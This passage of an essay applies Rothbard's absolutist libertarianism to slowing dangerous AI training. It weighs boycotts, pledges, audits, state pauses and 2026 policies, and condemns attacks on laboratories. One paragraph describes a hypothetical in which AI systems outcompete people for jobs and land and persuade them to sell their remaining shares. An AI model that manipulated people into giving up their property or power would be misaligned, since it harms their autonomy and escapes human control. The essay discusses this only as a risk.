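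An association has no more rights than its members, so it may stop a training run by force only if the run is aggression. Reason's *Will Rothbard's Free-Market Justice Suffice?* objects that such an association could arrest people who had never consented to its authority, as a state's police do. A follower of Rothbard can answer that nobody needs a burglar's consent to stop him. That answer is fair when everyone agrees what burglary is, but the two sides in a dispute over a training run disagree about whether it is aggression. The developer would probably hire an association that regarded training as peaceful business. The two associations could submit the dispute to a court, but the judges would then have to decide whether the run was aggression, which Rothbard's rules leave unclear.

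People could also protect themselves by agreement. Fegley and Dominiak suggest that property owners use covenants, privately owned communities or liability insurance to settle which weapons to allow, so that people who hate guns can live apart from people who like them. Landowners could ban data centres from their district in the same way. A ban would spare them the noise, but living far from a data centre does not protect anyone from a system that kills everybody. Any association that did reduce the danger would also protect people who had not paid for it, and Danneskjöld (2011), in *Free Rider Problems in Insurance-Based Private Defense*, treats such free riders as a persistent problem for private defence.

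### Boycotts, pledges and audits

Rothbard defends boycotts without reservation. In his view, people who picket a factory, hand out leaflets and urge everyone to stop buying from its owner violate no right, even if the owner loses a lot of money and their reasons are trivial. The owner would be the criminal if he broke up the protest by force. An absolutist may therefore refuse to work for an AI developer, buy its products, lend it money or sell it electricity, and may ask others to do the same.

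A refusal to sell chips would probably do the most to stop a dangerous run, since only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. But those companies earn a lot of money from AI developers, so they have the strongest reason to keep selling. A boycott by customers would have to be very large to matter, and a developer that had already bought its chips could finish its run anyway.

Developers could also agree among themselves to stop training. An absolutist would allow this, even though an antitrust authority might treat the agreement as an illegal cartel. But Rothbard thinks courts may not enforce a bare promise, such as a promise to marry or to make a gift, because breaking it takes nobody's property. On that view, courts could not enforce a promise to pause training either. Each company could instead give a trustee $10 billion, on condition that the money went to the others if that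 company resumed training. A court could enforce this arrangement, because the money would then belong to the others. It would not deter a company that expected to gain more than $10 billion from resuming.

Private audits work in a similar way, since a bank or a customer may insist on one before signing a contract. Rothbard counts fraud as implicit theft, so a developer that hid failed safety tests in order to sell a model would have stolen the buyers' money. Only the buyers could sue for this, because bystanders had bought nothing.

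### Attacks on laboratories

Under Rothbard's rule, anyone who burns down a data centre, sabotages a training run or hurts a researcher commits aggression. The owners and staff have not begun to attack anybody, and the attacker's estimate of the danger does not change that. Even someone certain that the run was aggression would have no right to endanger the cleaners or the firefighters. The reader who imagined Bob thinks force could be justified in principle, but adds that a lone attacker would go to prison, discredit everyone who shared his fears and delay the laboratory only briefly. The laboratories would then tighten their security and might hide their work.

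Rothbard is more lenient about speech than most people. He would not punish a speaker who merely urged a crowd to attack, but he would punish anyone who planned the attack with them.

Absolutists hold governments to the same rule. Reason magazine has quoted a proposal for an international coalition that would destroy rogue data centres through "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes", even at the risk of nuclear war. An absolutist would reject this proposal for the reasons Rothbard gave against all wars between states.

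### What libertarians wrote about AI in 2026

Few of the libertarians who wrote about AI in 2026 argued like Rothbard. Ball, who drafted the Trump administration's AI plan, describes himself in *Before Leviathan Wakes* as a libertarian in most ways that matter for policy. He opposes nearly all AI regulation, including pauses and bans, and is sceptical that AI will kill everyone. But he wants the state to manage catastrophic risks from people who misuse AI, for instance in cyberattacks on hospitals, banks and power plants. He complains that libertarians have mostly denied these risks, using more elaborate arguments as the evidence has grown.

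One of Ball's reasons is much like Weil's, that a company that could never pay for a disaster has too little reason to prevent it. He also has a strategic reason. He expects national-security officials to try to take control of advanced AI once they understand it, and he hopes that a narrow role for the state, with private institutions between it and the laboratories, will stop them. This may be good politics, but Hyperdimensional offers no principle an absolutist can accept, because Ball would permit a small amount of coercion to prevent a larger amount, as Volokh does with taxes for the police.

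Zach Weissmueller, writing in Reason in May 2026, opposed Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed moratorium on new data centres. He recalled a nineteenth-century cartoon that called electricity an "unrestrained demon" and argued that a moratorium would help America's rivals. He also quoted Ball's warning that a ban on AI development would require mass surveillance, seizures of private property and capital controls. These objections are serious and an absolutist can use them, but they are mostly about consequences. Somebody who thought extinction likely enough could accept them all and still support the moratorium. Rothbard's objection, that the government has no right to stop a peaceful builder, would still apply even if the surveillance were mild and the rivals agreed to stop too.

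Weissmueller would prefer to train AI systems to respect liberty. That would help against a system that robs or kills people, but a system could obey the non-aggression principle and still leave people with nothing. In the discussion of Soares's essay, one reader described AI systems that gradually become better than people at everything, take all the jobs and outbid people for land and resources. An absolutist could not object, because nobody would use force and Rothbard's theory protects the physical integrity of property, not its value. Others answered that people could live on rent from their land or on shares in AI companies. The first reader doubted that they would keep either for long, because a cleverer system could persuade them to sell.

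### Four measures of 2026

An absolutist should find embedded evaluators the easiest measure to accept. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI promised to match it. The companies are inviting people onto their own property, which violates nobody's rights. But on Rothbard's theory of contract, they may withdraw the invitation whenever they like unless they have also put up money.

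It is less clear that an absolutist could accept the White House accord, which Donald Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. It commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and no court can enforce it. An absolutist would not object to these commitments if the companies were free to refuse them. But Rothbard counts intimidation as a form of invasion, and the companies knew that the Pentagon had called Anthropic a supply chain threat after a disagreement over a contract. The absolutist would therefore want to know what would have happened to a company that did not sign. He would also object to using taxes to pay any official who oversees the accord.

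Illinois's mandatory audits fail Rothbard's test, even if the auditors do exactly what an embedded evaluator does. A company that turns away an evaluator breaks a promise, but the state can punish one that refuses a mandatory audit. Rothbard rejected building inspections for the same reason. He would let an insurer require an identical audit as a condition of cover, and the public might end up equally well informed. In practice, though, the insurer can only refuse to insure a company that says no, and the company may decide to go without insurance.

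A pause that the state imposes on everyone is the hardest measure for an absolutist to accept. It would probably apply to all training runs above a certain size, including many whose owners threaten nobody, and he cannot let officials stop those in order to catch the dangerous one. He could take a different view of a single run if somebody proved that it was aggression. Rothbard thought that the state had no right to its taxes, but he would not say that a policeman who stops a murderer violates the murderer's rights. The absolutist would object instead to the tax that paid the policeman. However, he demands stronger proof of aggression than anyone has yet produced about a training run.

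An absolutist libertarian can still support a good deal that would slow AI developers down. Developers may pause their own work, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in. He can also ask governments to end subsidies for data centres and contracts to supply armies with AI. Neither step would violate anybody's rights, though ending government support would have little effect on a company that private investors were willing to fund.
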